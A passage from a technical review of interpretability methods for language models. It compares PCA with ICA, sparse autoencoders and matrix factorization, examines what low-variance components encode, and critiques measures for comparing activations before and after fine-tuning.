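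PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it can miss structure that is obvious in a plot. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If their activations are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of the resulting points is 1.5 times the identity matrix, the same as for a round cloud with no features. If only one feature is active at a time, the points form a three-pointed star, but the covariance matrix does not show this pattern.

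Other methods use this extra information. Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the principal components to equal variance, then looks for directions along which the data is least like a bell curve. In the 60-degree example, the rescaling puts the two features at right angles, and the second step can find them as long as their activations are not both bell-shaped. ICA still returns at most D directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn many more, so in principle it could assign one to each arm of the star. *ICA Lens* (2026) matched ICA directions with the nearest directions in public autoencoders and found only partial agreement.

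### PCA compared with other methods

PCA has usually done worse than sparse autoencoders at finding and controlling concepts. Cunningham and colleagues made one of the early comparisons in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). A 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues tested both steering and concept detection, which measures whether a direction responds to a concept in the text. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse on both tasks than most of the baselines, including sparse autoencoders. Neither comparison shows how PCA would perform on hidden MLP activations.

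Chen and colleagues compared the methods on factual knowledge in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They refer to "MLP activations", but the public autoencoders they used were trained on MLP outputs, according to *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025). The test sentences stated facts such as a region's official language. Chen and colleagues removed the most active directions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They also computed the interpretability score described earlier. The table gives the sparse autoencoder's advantage as Cohen's d, where values above 0.8 count as large.

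| Autoencoder compared with | Drop in answer probability, 2B | Drop in answer probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| PCA | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Random directions | 2.94 | 3.81 | 1.64 | 2.09 |

PCA did much better than random directions but worse than ICA, the strongest alternative to the autoencoder. In the 9B model, removing the autoencoder's features lowered the answer probability by about 78%, roughly 1.3 times as much as removing ICA's components. The autoencoder's interpretability score was also about twice as high as ICA's.

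The size of the gap is hard to trust. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the whole activation from the remaining features, so any reconstruction error also lowered the answer probability. They removed every direction above 30% of the maximum activation, so the number removed could differ greatly between methods. They also describe using four times as many ICA components and orthogonal random directions as the activation has dimensions, which is impossible for both. The ranking is plausible because it agrees with the other comparisons, but the exact ratios probably depend on these choices.

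**Matrix factorization.** Shafran and colleagues' paper is the retitled version of the one introduced in the first section, and its method works on the hidden activations. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization approximates the table of activations A, with one column per token, as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and the method keeps only the largest weights. The entries of Y measure how much of each feature a token contains and cannot be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted. PCA scores can have either sign, so two large components may partly cancel when added to reconstruct a vector.

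To test concept detection, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from its most strongly associated texts, then write five sentences that expressed the concept and five that did not. The detection score is the logarithm of the feature's average match with the first set divided by its average match with the second, so it is positive if the feature responds more to the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the factorization's features had positive scores. They did about as well as large public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than small autoencoders trained on the same hidden activations with the same number of features.

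To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while the models continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions and sampled eight continuations for each, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and only the best result for each feature counted. The factorization beat the autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. On 50 examples, the automated ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ones. Shafran and colleagues tested no more than 400 features per layer, so the method may not work as well at the scale of large autoencoders.

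The study shows that decomposing hidden activations can be useful for steering. It left out PCA and ICA because of earlier results from Wu, Cunningham and their colleagues, so it doesn't measure how much worse PCA would perform.

A finding in GPT-2 Large suggests why PCA might struggle with MLP activations. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Features that share neurons this way overlap, while PCA's components must be orthogonal. PCA would therefore tend to represent the features as one component for days in general and several for contrasts between days, with no component for Thursday.

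Chen and colleagues' results support the usual view that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than single neurons. The features' average interpretability score was about four times as high as the neurons', and removing features from the residual stream lowered the probability of correct answers about 1.9 times as much as removing neurons did.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average values. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the right verb, and removing the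 circuit destroys that preference.

Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of individual entries of the MLP output. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and these circuits were as compact as those made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underrated neurons partly because they used entries of the MLP output as the baseline.

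In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 of the most meaningful ones into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state.

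Arora and colleagues' result matters for PCA of hidden activations, although they did not test PCA and their method chose neurons for a particular task, while PCA uses no task information. If the neurons already form a compact set of units, principal components may make them harder to see, because each component can combine thousands of neurons. This concern does not apply to PCA of the MLP output, which has no neuron axes.

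### Where PCA still has the advantage

PCA takes little compute, and an exact calculation gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, as long as the eigenvalues are distinct. Training an autoencoder requires choosing its size and sparsity, and its most important features can change with the random seed.

*Position* (2025) notes that PCA gives the lowest reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are both linear. No other fixed set of k directions captures more variance across the whole sample. An autoencoder with k active features can do better because it chooses a different set of k features for each token.

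These properties suit PCA to tasks that need stable axes more than they need one direction per concept, such as measuring how far an altered model has moved from the original. PCA can also help locate where a model holds a particular piece of information. Barez and colleagues report that it beats sparse autoencoders in some localization tests, although it generally does worse than simple methods trained on labels.

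## What the minor components encode

Most of a layer's principal components are minor, and widening a feed-forward layer mostly adds more of them. A minor component might contain noise (variation that later layers ignore), features that are strong but rare, or information that the model uses often but represents weakly. A small eigenvalue is compatible with all of these, so telling them apart takes other evidence, most of which comes from the residual stream.

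### Why rare features have little variance

Suppose a feature shifts a token's activation by a distance a along some direction when it is present, and has no effect otherwise. If it is present on a fraction p of tokens, the average shift is pa and the variance is

p(a − pa)² + (1 − p)(pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

A feature that has size a on half of all tokens and is zero on the rest contributes 0.25a² to the variance. A feature of the same size on 0.1% of tokens contributes 0.000999a², about 1/250 as much, and would have to be about 16 times larger to contribute equally. Massive activations are also rare, but they are large enough to dominate PC1.

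A rare feature can be easy to read even when the variance along its direction is low. Suppose the other tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1a along that direction. The total variance along it is then about 0.011a², less than a twentieth of what the common feature contributes. But the tokens with the rare feature are ten standard deviations away from the rest, so a neuron with a threshold halfway between would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

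PCA will not usually give a rare feature its own component, because it cannot separate features of equal variance even when they are orthogonal. If 250 features are equally rare and of the same size, each component could mix many unrelated ones. Someone reading the texts that score highest on one of these components would probably see no common theme, and could wrongly conclude that the component is noise.

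In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested the effect of rarity in small standalone networks. Each network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less of the variance in the second-to-last layer. The researchers suggest that common features are learned earlier because they receive more training updates. However, part of the gap would exist even if both features had the same size *a*, because the rarer one would contribute only 36% as much variance (0.09a² against 0.25a²).

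### Keeping or deleting the tail

A direct way to test whether minor components hold useful information is to keep only those components. In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) did this with word embeddings, an older technique that assigns each word one fixed vector. They split the 300 components of each of three embedding sets into thirds, averaged the word vectors in each sentence, and trained simple classifiers on the result. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree from eight possible answers.

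| Embeddings | Variance share: top, middle, bottom third | Tree-depth accuracy: top, middle, bottom third |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 53%, 37%, 10% | 28.2%, 24.8%, 26.9% |
| word2vec | 63%, 22%, 15% | 42.5%, 43.5%, 44.6% |
| fastText | 75%, 16%, 9% | 50.7%, 51.0%, 56.8% |

In fastText, the bottom third of components had an eighth of the top third's variance and still did better. When Raunak and colleagues tested components one at a time on two grammar tasks, the best component for each task was in the bottom third. They concluded, roughly, that variance and grammatical information are unrelated, in which case the best component for any one task would fall in the bottom third a third of the time by chance. Variance was a better guide to performance on nine more ordinary tasks, such as judging sentiment. The top third beat the bottom third in 25 of 27 comparisons, although often by only a few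 points.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) instead kept only the leading components of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. Two components held 90% of the variance after block 3. The third column below uses that figure to estimate how much of the remaining variance each cut preserved.

| Components kept | Share of total variance | Approximate share outside the first two | Perplexity |
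|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 50% | 3,441 |
| 64 | 99% | 90% | 524 |
| 256 | 99.9% | 99% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 100% | 47 |

The first row looks surprising only because the total variance includes the two large components. These are probably due mostly to massive activations, which account for almost all of PC1's dominance in GPT-2. Keeping 95% of the variance therefore discards about half of the variation among ordinary tokens. The third row is harder to explain this way, since discarding about 1% of that variation tripled the perplexity. However, errors may have built up over several blocks, and there was no comparison with random errors of the same size.

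Salfati also added noise along each component with a standard deviation of 1% of the vector's length. The predictions changed by about the same amount for all 768 components. This is evidence that later layers don't ignore the minor components, although a layer can be sensitive to a direction that normally carries no information. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. If sensitivity is uniform, importance is proportional to variance and just as concentrated, which contradicts Salfati's conclusion that importance is spread broadly.

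Salfati looked for the directions in a middle block of Mistral 7B that best predict the last block's output. The top 128 of these overlapped by 4% with the top 128 principal components, close to the 3% expected of two random subspaces of that size. The low overlap is weak evidence, though, because the method had to fit 4,096 dimensions on each side using only 8,192 calibration tokens. With so little data, it can find strong correlations in pure noise.

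As described earlier, Wang and colleagues needed nearly all the dimensions of a middle MLP output in Llama-3.1-8B to repair the damage from removing it, so a large part of the tail must contribute something, even if each component adds only a little. However, SliceGPT removed the smallest quarter of the coordinates at OPT 66B's layer inputs with little rise in perplexity. The smallest components may therefore be nearly dispensable in a large model, at least for average prediction, though a rare feature could be lost without changing the average much.

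### Training order in Llama-3.2-1B

A classifier trained on labelled examples can easily detect some information outside the leading components. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed this in *Fresh in Memory* for the order in which a model learned facts. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group at a time, making five passes over each.

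Afterwards they asked the model what each string meant, using a question format absent from the fine-tuning data, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. At layer 13 of 16, the average activations of the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, fell on a nearly straight line in training order. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on names it had not seen. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Probes stayed at chance when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the labels were shuffled.

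PCA would not have revealed this signal. In a version of the experiment with two training stages, PC1 explained less than 7% of the variance at the same layer and token, PC2 less than 6%, and the first ten components together less than 30%. The two groups overlapped completely when plotted on PC1 and PC2, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in low-variance directions.

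The plot covers only two components, so it does not fully support that conclusion. Some of the signal could lie in PC3 to PC10. Removing the first ten components and retraining the probe would test this. In the six-stage experiment, the plane that best separated the group averages held 1.13% of the total variance. This is much less than PC1 holds, but more than the roughly 0.1% held by an average pair of directions in a 2,048-entry residual stream. The signal is therefore weaker than the leading components but not necessarily among the weakest.

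*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of representations, four of them from text-embedding models. In each set, the learned direction accounted for more variance than any of 500 random directions.

A probe can be accurate along a low-variance direction because its accuracy depends only on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within each group along that direction. If two groups of equal size and spread have normally distributed scores, 90% accuracy requires their means to be about 2.6 within-group standard deviations apart. Group membership then accounts for about 62% of the variance along the probe's direction, however little that direction adds to the layer's total variance.

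High accuracy is also weak evidence that a probe has found the exact direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed residual-stream directions for 1,036 concepts by taking the average activation on stories about each concept and subtracting the average on stories about its opposite. With eight stories on each side, the directions separated new stories well, but two directions for the same concept computed from independent sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.9. A researcher should therefore check that a probe's direction is stable across independent samples before claiming that it avoids the leading components.

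It is less clear whether the model uses its record of training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to say which stage a name came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of held-out names. The model's later computation can therefore access this information, but they do not claim that the model ordinarily uses it. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, probe accuracy was still about 63%. They suggest that training may put no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task, so the signal could persist without being useful.

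### Are minor components specific to individual texts?

Xiao and colleagues claim that the leading components encode what related texts have in common, such as topic and syntax, while the minor components encode details specific to each sample. They use this to explain why changes to minor components are harder to reverse by relearning.

To make the claim precise, they divide a sample's score on component k into two parts:

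a_k(x) = s_k(c) + ε_k(x)

Here c is the context that the sample x comes from, such as a topic or document, s_k(c) is the average score in that context, and ε_k(x) is the sample's deviation from it. Their agreement measure is the share of the component's variance that comes from the context averages:

ρ_k = Var(s_k(c)) / σ_k²

The denominator σ_k² is the component's eigenvalue. If a component has a variance of 5 and the context averages have a variance of 4, ρ is 0.8, and knowing the context removes most of the uncertainty about the score. Xiao and colleagues state that ρ is close to 1 for leading components and close to 0 for minor ones. This is an assumption, because they did not estimate ρ for any component in their experiments.

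The definition of ρ does not tie it to variance. A PC1 that separates the first token from all the others has a very large variance, but its ρ is near zero because the difference occurs within every text. The same is true of components that follow token position. Conversely, a feature present throughout every text on one very rare topic would have little variance and a ρ near 1. The claim could still be true on average, but this needs to be measured.

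The WMDP-Cyber forget set is suitable for estimating ρ because it has several sentences for each question, so each question could serve as a context. The estimate would be the average product of two tokens' scores on a component, with the tokens from different sentences about the same question, divided by the component's eigenvalue. Shuffling the sentences between questions would give a baseline. The components should come from separate text, because the forget set is too small for both fitting the tail of the spectrum and testing it. Even the leading components might have a low ρ, since the PCA includes every token and tokens differ greatly within a sentence.

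*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports this type of measurement for late hidden states in GPT-2 Small, grouped by the next token in the text. About 90% of the variance lies within the groups and only 9% between them. The overall between-group share is the average of ρ over all components, weighted by variance, so components that together hold half the variance cannot have an average ρ above about 0.19 for this grouping. Next-token groups are not topics, so this result does not refute Xiao and colleagues, but it shows that agreement can fall far below 1 even for a grouping that matters directly to the model's task.

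Their argument also has a step that depends on ρ being exactly zero. They estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update along component k, for a batch of B samples, as

√(Bρ_k / (1 − ρ_k))

When ρ is 0.01, the ratio is about 0.6 with 32 samples, so noise dominates, but it rises to about 5.7 with 3,200 samples. For any ρ above zero, enough varied data would eventually reveal the shared part, which contradicts Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of fine-tuning on related data can reliably restore the minor components. The slower recovery they observe does not show whether these components are specific to individual texts, because another part of their theory predicts slow recovery from low variance alone.

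### Variance as a guide to function

The broader objection to ranking directions by variance starts from the small network described earlier. It computed an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd) equally well, but gave the easy one far more variance.

When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann kept only the top two components of the second-to-last layer, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Dropping the leading components instead preserved the hard feature better than the easy one. Training on additional easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

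Shifting the activations along one feature's direction reversed the network's answers for that feature, but didn't change its answers for the other feature unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift even though it accounted for less of the variance, so low variance did not mean low influence.

Similar biases appeared in their transformers. Features that the model had to output earlier tended to account for more variance, as did features with more possible values. Near the output, a noun's identity accounted for more variance than whether it was singular or plural. In one experiment, however, ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that the hardest features always have the least variance.

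The AI safety organization Apollo Research takes the objection further in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The post argues that methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders tend to find "features of the activations", which describe the data's statistical structure, rather than "features of the model", which the model's own computation uses. Activations inherit many patterns from the input text, and a model of limited size cannot use all of them.

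In one of the post's examples, ten hidden MLP neurons together approximate x², and W_down reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space. The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation, and nothing in the activations distinguishes the useful one.

A two-neuron example shows how badly variance can mislead about a component's importance. The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and W_down adds them, so the layer outputs |x|. If x is standard normal, each neuron has a variance of about 0.34, and their covariance is about −0.16. PC1 is the difference between the neurons, which is proportional to x, and it holds 73% of the variance. PC2 is their sum, which is proportional to |x|, and it holds the other 27%. W_down maps PC1 to zero, so the layer's output comes entirely from the smaller component.

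Moving the PCA to the MLP output solves this problem, because W_down has already removed the unused direction. It helps less in the post's more realistic case, where a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and writes the results into a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. The outputs must then overlap, and PCA still uses no information about which directions later layers read. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommends adding that information from weights, gradients or several layers at once. Sondej and Yang partly do this by applying PCA to gradients as well as activations.

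There are good replies to the stronger forms of the objection. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy, high-variance feature in their network did control its behaviour, so what PCA found was true but incomplete. They also warn that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, because many components are noise. Their small network had two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its second-to-last layer could affect its answers. Raunak and colleagues' classification results also suggest that variance is an imperfect guide to a component's usefulness, but better than none.

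Interventions can confirm that a component matters, but they do not fully remove the bias. Researchers usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a feature those methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to searching only where the light is good. They recommend first describing the system's behaviour in full, then looking for the representations behind each part of it. This is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model.

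Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because training them to minimize squared error also favours high-variance features. Leaving out a feature that is active with magnitude a on a fraction p of tokens adds at least p(1 − p)a² to the average squared error, the same quantity that makes rare features minor in PCA. Unlike a principal component, a rare feature in an autoencoder does not count towards the number of active features on tokens where it is absent. The main constraint is whether the autoencoder can learn enough features to include it.

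The variance that autoencoders leave unexplained could therefore contain many rare features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance at almost every site tested, including MLP layers. If the explained 90% consisted of independent features, each present on half of all tokens, the missing 10% could hold about 28 features of the same size, each present on 0.1% of tokens, for every common feature captured. The missing variance could equally be noise, and the explained share doesn't show which it is. In Pythia-70m, that share was about the same for the trained model as for an untrained copy.

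## Comparing components before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, so a PCA refitted afterwards will nearly always return somewhat different components. The differences matter little if the activations still vary along the same directions, the same texts score high and low, and later layers use those directions in the same way. Training may instead have shifted the average activation along the existing directions, as if it had added a constant vector. It may also have created new directions, along which the activations used to vary very little. Subtracting one vector would undo a constant shift, but it would not remove variation along a new direction.

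Researchers use several measures to compare components, and no single one can tell these outcomes apart.

### The cosine between two first components

The simplest measure is the cosine between the PC1s of the two models at the same layer, which Xu and colleagues call PCA similarity:

similarity = v₁ · v₁′

Here v₁ comes from the original model and v₁′ from the fine-tuned one, both scaled to length one. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so values of −1 and 1 mean the same thing, and the absolute value is safer to use. Xu and colleagues, however, interpret a value near −1 as a reversal of direction.

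The first principal components (PC1) before and after fine-tuning can have a similarity of 0 even when the distribution of activations has barely changed. Suppose the original activations have a variance of 1.05 along one axis and 1.00 along another, and fine-tuning swaps the two values. PC1 then moves from the first axis to the second, so the similarity between the old and new PC1 is 0. However, the top two components still span the same subspace, and neither variance has changed by more than 5%.

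The similarity can also drop without a complete swap. If the variances stay at 1.05 and 1.00 but the two coordinates acquire a covariance of 0.05, PC1 turns by 32 degrees and the similarity drops to 0.85. With variances of 6 and 1, the same covariance would turn PC1 by about half a degree. Xu and colleagues cite the Davis–Kahan theorem for this dependence on the gap between the top two eigenvalues. Reporting the gap alongside the similarity would therefore help.

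The opposite failure is probably more common in language models. When massive activations produce PC1, the similarity between PC1 before and after fine-tuning can stay near 1 even if everything else changes. In GPT-2's residual stream, PC1 accounts for 96.7% of the variance and mostly separates the first token from the rest. Fine-tuning could rearrange the remaining 3.3%, which includes nearly all the differences between ordinary tokens, without noticeably changing PC1's direction.

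### Movement of the mean

A second family of measures tracks where the average activation goes. Let δ be the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's, on the same texts. The PCA shift along PC1 is δ · v₁, the distance the mean has moved along the original PC1. Xu and colleagues combine the movement along PC1 and PC2 into one distance per layer:

d = √((δ · v₁)² + (δ · v₂)²)

The average of d over all layers is their mean PCA distance.

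This measure, d, uses only two of the thousands of directions. If the mean of a 4,096-entry vector moves 10 units in a random direction, d will typically be about 0.2. It will be zero if the mean moves along PC3, or if the spread of the activations changes while the mean stays the same. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead measures the full distance between the two means and uses the PC1–PC2 plane only for pictures.

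Raw distances are also not comparable across models or layers, because the scale of activations varies. Dividing δ · v₁ by √λ₁, the standard deviation along PC1, would make them more comparable. Massive activations can also distort the result. If 1% of tokens lie 2,000 units from the rest along PC1 and fine-tuning raises their share to 2%, the mean moves by 20 units even if the activations of the remaining tokens stay the same.

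Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a version of Xu and colleagues' measure that averages the coordinates over layers before taking the distance, so movements in opposite directions cancel. If the mean moves by +10 along PC1 in one layer and by −10 in another, Xu and colleagues' measure gives 10 and this one gives 0. The result also depends on the arbitrary signs of the components, since reversing PC1 in the second layer would change it from 0 to 10. Fixing the signs by a consistent rule makes the result reproducible but doesn't make it more meaningful.

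Huan and colleagues' formula also does not specify whether the axes come from the original model or from a new PCA of each model. If the axes are refitted, a rotation of PC1 can look like a shift in the mean. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses the same kind of formula.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Principal angles solve the swap problem by comparing the top k components as a group. Put the original model's top k components in the columns of a matrix B and the fine-tuned model's in B′. The singular values of BᵀB′ are the cosines of k angles, the first being the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) summarizes them as

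overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. In the example with variances of 1.05 and 1.00, the overlap is 1 for k = 2.

The same problem can return when the cutoff k falls between two nearly equal eigenvalues. If the second and third components swap places, the overlap for k = 2 falls from 1 to 0.5. It is therefore better to place the cutoff at a clear gap in the spectrum or to report several values of k. The measure also weights every direction equally, so a PC1 with 90% of the variance counts as much as a PC2 with 1%.

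Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/D. In a language model, this value is so small that exceeding it shows little. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space within one instruction-tuned model, which gives a random value of about 0.0008. Between medicine and finance, the overlap was 0.51 for persona, 0.49 for topic and 0.82 for style. All three are more than 600 times the random value, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions from the raw values.

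Some papers report the median angle instead, which with k = 10 can stay near zero even if four of the ten directions are completely new. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) uses the median to compare separately fine-tuned translation models. Their hidden representations diverged substantially in the upper layers, although the models activated largely the same neurons.

Overlap between sets of active neurons does not establish that principal components match, because the components also depend on how the neurons covary. In the two-neuron example from the first section, each neuron had a variance of 5, the covariance was 4, and PC1 pointed along (1, 1). If the covariance became −4 and the variances stayed the same, PC1 would point along (1, −1), at right angles to its original direction.

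**Variance captured.** Another option is to ask how well the old components describe the new activations. Let Σ′ be the fine-tuned model's covariance matrix and λ′ its eigenvalues. The ratio

R_k = (v₁ᵀΣ′v₁ + … + v_kᵀΣ′v_k) / (λ′₁ + … + λ′_k)

compares the variance captured by the original model's top k components with the most that any k directions could capture. In the swap example, R₁ is 1.00/1.05, or 0.95, and R₂ is 1. This is a much more sensible description of the change than a PCA similarity of 0.

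The ratio weights directions by variance, so if PC1 accounts for most of the variance, the ratio can stay near 1 even when the other components change. It also depends on which model supplies the components. Suppose the original activations vary equally along three axes and the fine-tuned activations vary only along the first. The original model's three components capture all of the fine-tuned variance, but the fine-tuned model's single nonzero component captures only a third of the original variance. Computing the ratio in both directions would reveal this collapse.

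In principle, a researcher can search for new directions by finding the v that maximizes vᵀΣ′v / vᵀΣv, the factor by which the variance along v has grown, where Σ and Σ′ are the activation covariance matrices before and after fine-tuning. The solutions satisfy Σ′v = κΣv, where κ is that factor. With few tokens, the largest factors tend to come from minor components whose original variance the sample underestimates. The test is therefore most useful after discarding directions that PCA cannot estimate reliably, and a direction it finds should also appear in held-out text.

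### Comparing how the inputs are arranged

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), used in the section on leading components to compare layers, can also compare two models at the same layer if both are given the same tokens. Unlike the other measures, CKA depends on which token has which score. In the swap example, CKA is 0.999 if each token's coordinates only stretch or shrink to give the new variances.

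CKA measures whether tokens have the same similarities to one another in two sets of activations, not whether the activations occupy the same subspace. It therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' description of values near 1 as nearly identical subspaces and values near 0 as near-orthogonal ones. Rotating every activation into previously unused dimensions leaves CKA at exactly 1, although the old and new subspaces are orthogonal. If the tokens instead swapped activations with one another, the covariance matrix and all the components would stay the same, but CKA would fall towards 0.

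Because CKA depends mostly on the leading components, it can miss changes in the rest. If PC1 keeps its scores and 97% of the variance, replacing the other 3% with unrelated variation still leaves CKA at 0.999 or higher. Small samples also inflate CKA. For two independent sets of noise activations, each with N tokens in D dimensions, the expected CKA is about D/(D + N), or about 0.8 for 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions.

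The table shows the measures for five artificial changes. The mean is zero except in rows where the change shifts it, and there are many more tokens than dimensions.

| Change | PC1 similarity | Mean PCA distance | Top-two overlap | Variance captured, R₂ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of 1.05 and 1.00 swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| PC1 keeps 97% of the variance; the rest moves to new directions with unrelated scores | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | At least 0.97 | At least 0.999 |
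| Mean moves 10 units along PC3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cloud rotates into unused dimensions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens exchange places at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |

In the third row, every measure reports that nothing has happened. The full distance between the means would be 10.

### Working from the differences

A researcher can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other token by token, and analyse the differences. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with up to 2,000 tokens per layer. It centres the differences, applies an SVD, and keeps enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, up to 50.

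This approach finds the directions of change instead of checking a few axes chosen in advance. But centring removes δ, so the analysis cannot detect a shift that is the same for every token. The missing part is easy to recover, because

average squared length of the differences = ‖δ‖² + total variance of the differences

If the average squared length is 100 and δ has length 9, a constant shift accounts for 81% of the change. Subtracting δ from the fine-tuned model's activations while it runs would then test whether the shift causes the new behaviour. Because of the limit of 50 directions, a result of 50 could mean that the change needs 50 directions or 1,000.

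### How much change to expect from sampling

None of these measures has a natural threshold for a large change, so a good baseline is to refit the original model's PCA on different samples of text and compare the results with each other. If two random halves of the texts give a PC1 similarity of 0.9, a similarity of 0.9 between the original and fine-tuned models is no evidence that training changed PC1.

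When eigenvalues are nearly tied, the baseline can be lower than expected. With 1,000 independent vectors and variances of 1.05 and 1.00, a typical sampling error in the covariance is about 0.03. This error alone rotates PC1 by about 26 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.9. Resampling should use whole texts because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Resampling the texts many times and recomputing the comparison each time, with the same texts for both models, also shows how stable the measured change is. The split-half baseline shows how large that change would look if training had changed nothing. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that its subspaces were stable under resampling and far above a random baseline. For CKA, shuffling the rows of one matrix gives a suitable baseline.

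If a researcher drops tokens with extremely long activation vectors separately in each model, the two samples may no longer contain the same tokens. Dropping every token that is extreme in either model from both samples keeps them matched. The number of extreme tokens in each model is also informative.

### Role components in Gemma 2

The clearest evidence that components can survive fine-tuning comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the characters a language model can play. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "bard" or "consultant". Each role had five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. They used another model to rate how fully each response adopted its role, and left out responses that did not adopt it.

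For each role, they averaged the activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. The activations came from the middle layer's "post-MLP residual stream", which is the residual stream after the MLP's output has been added, not the MLP output itself. They then subtracted the mean from the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors and ran PCA on them. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

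In all three models, PC1 ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst. Each model's normal assistant character was close to the reviewer and analyst end of PC1 but at intermediate positions on the other leading components. The roles' alignments with PC1 were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

Gemma was available as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to act as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned model's responses through the base model and repeated the analysis. The cosine similarities between the matching components were 0.93 for PC1, 0.87 for PC2 and 0.83 for PC3. Lu and colleagues describe the components as nearly identical and suggest that the base model had already learned these axes from its training text.

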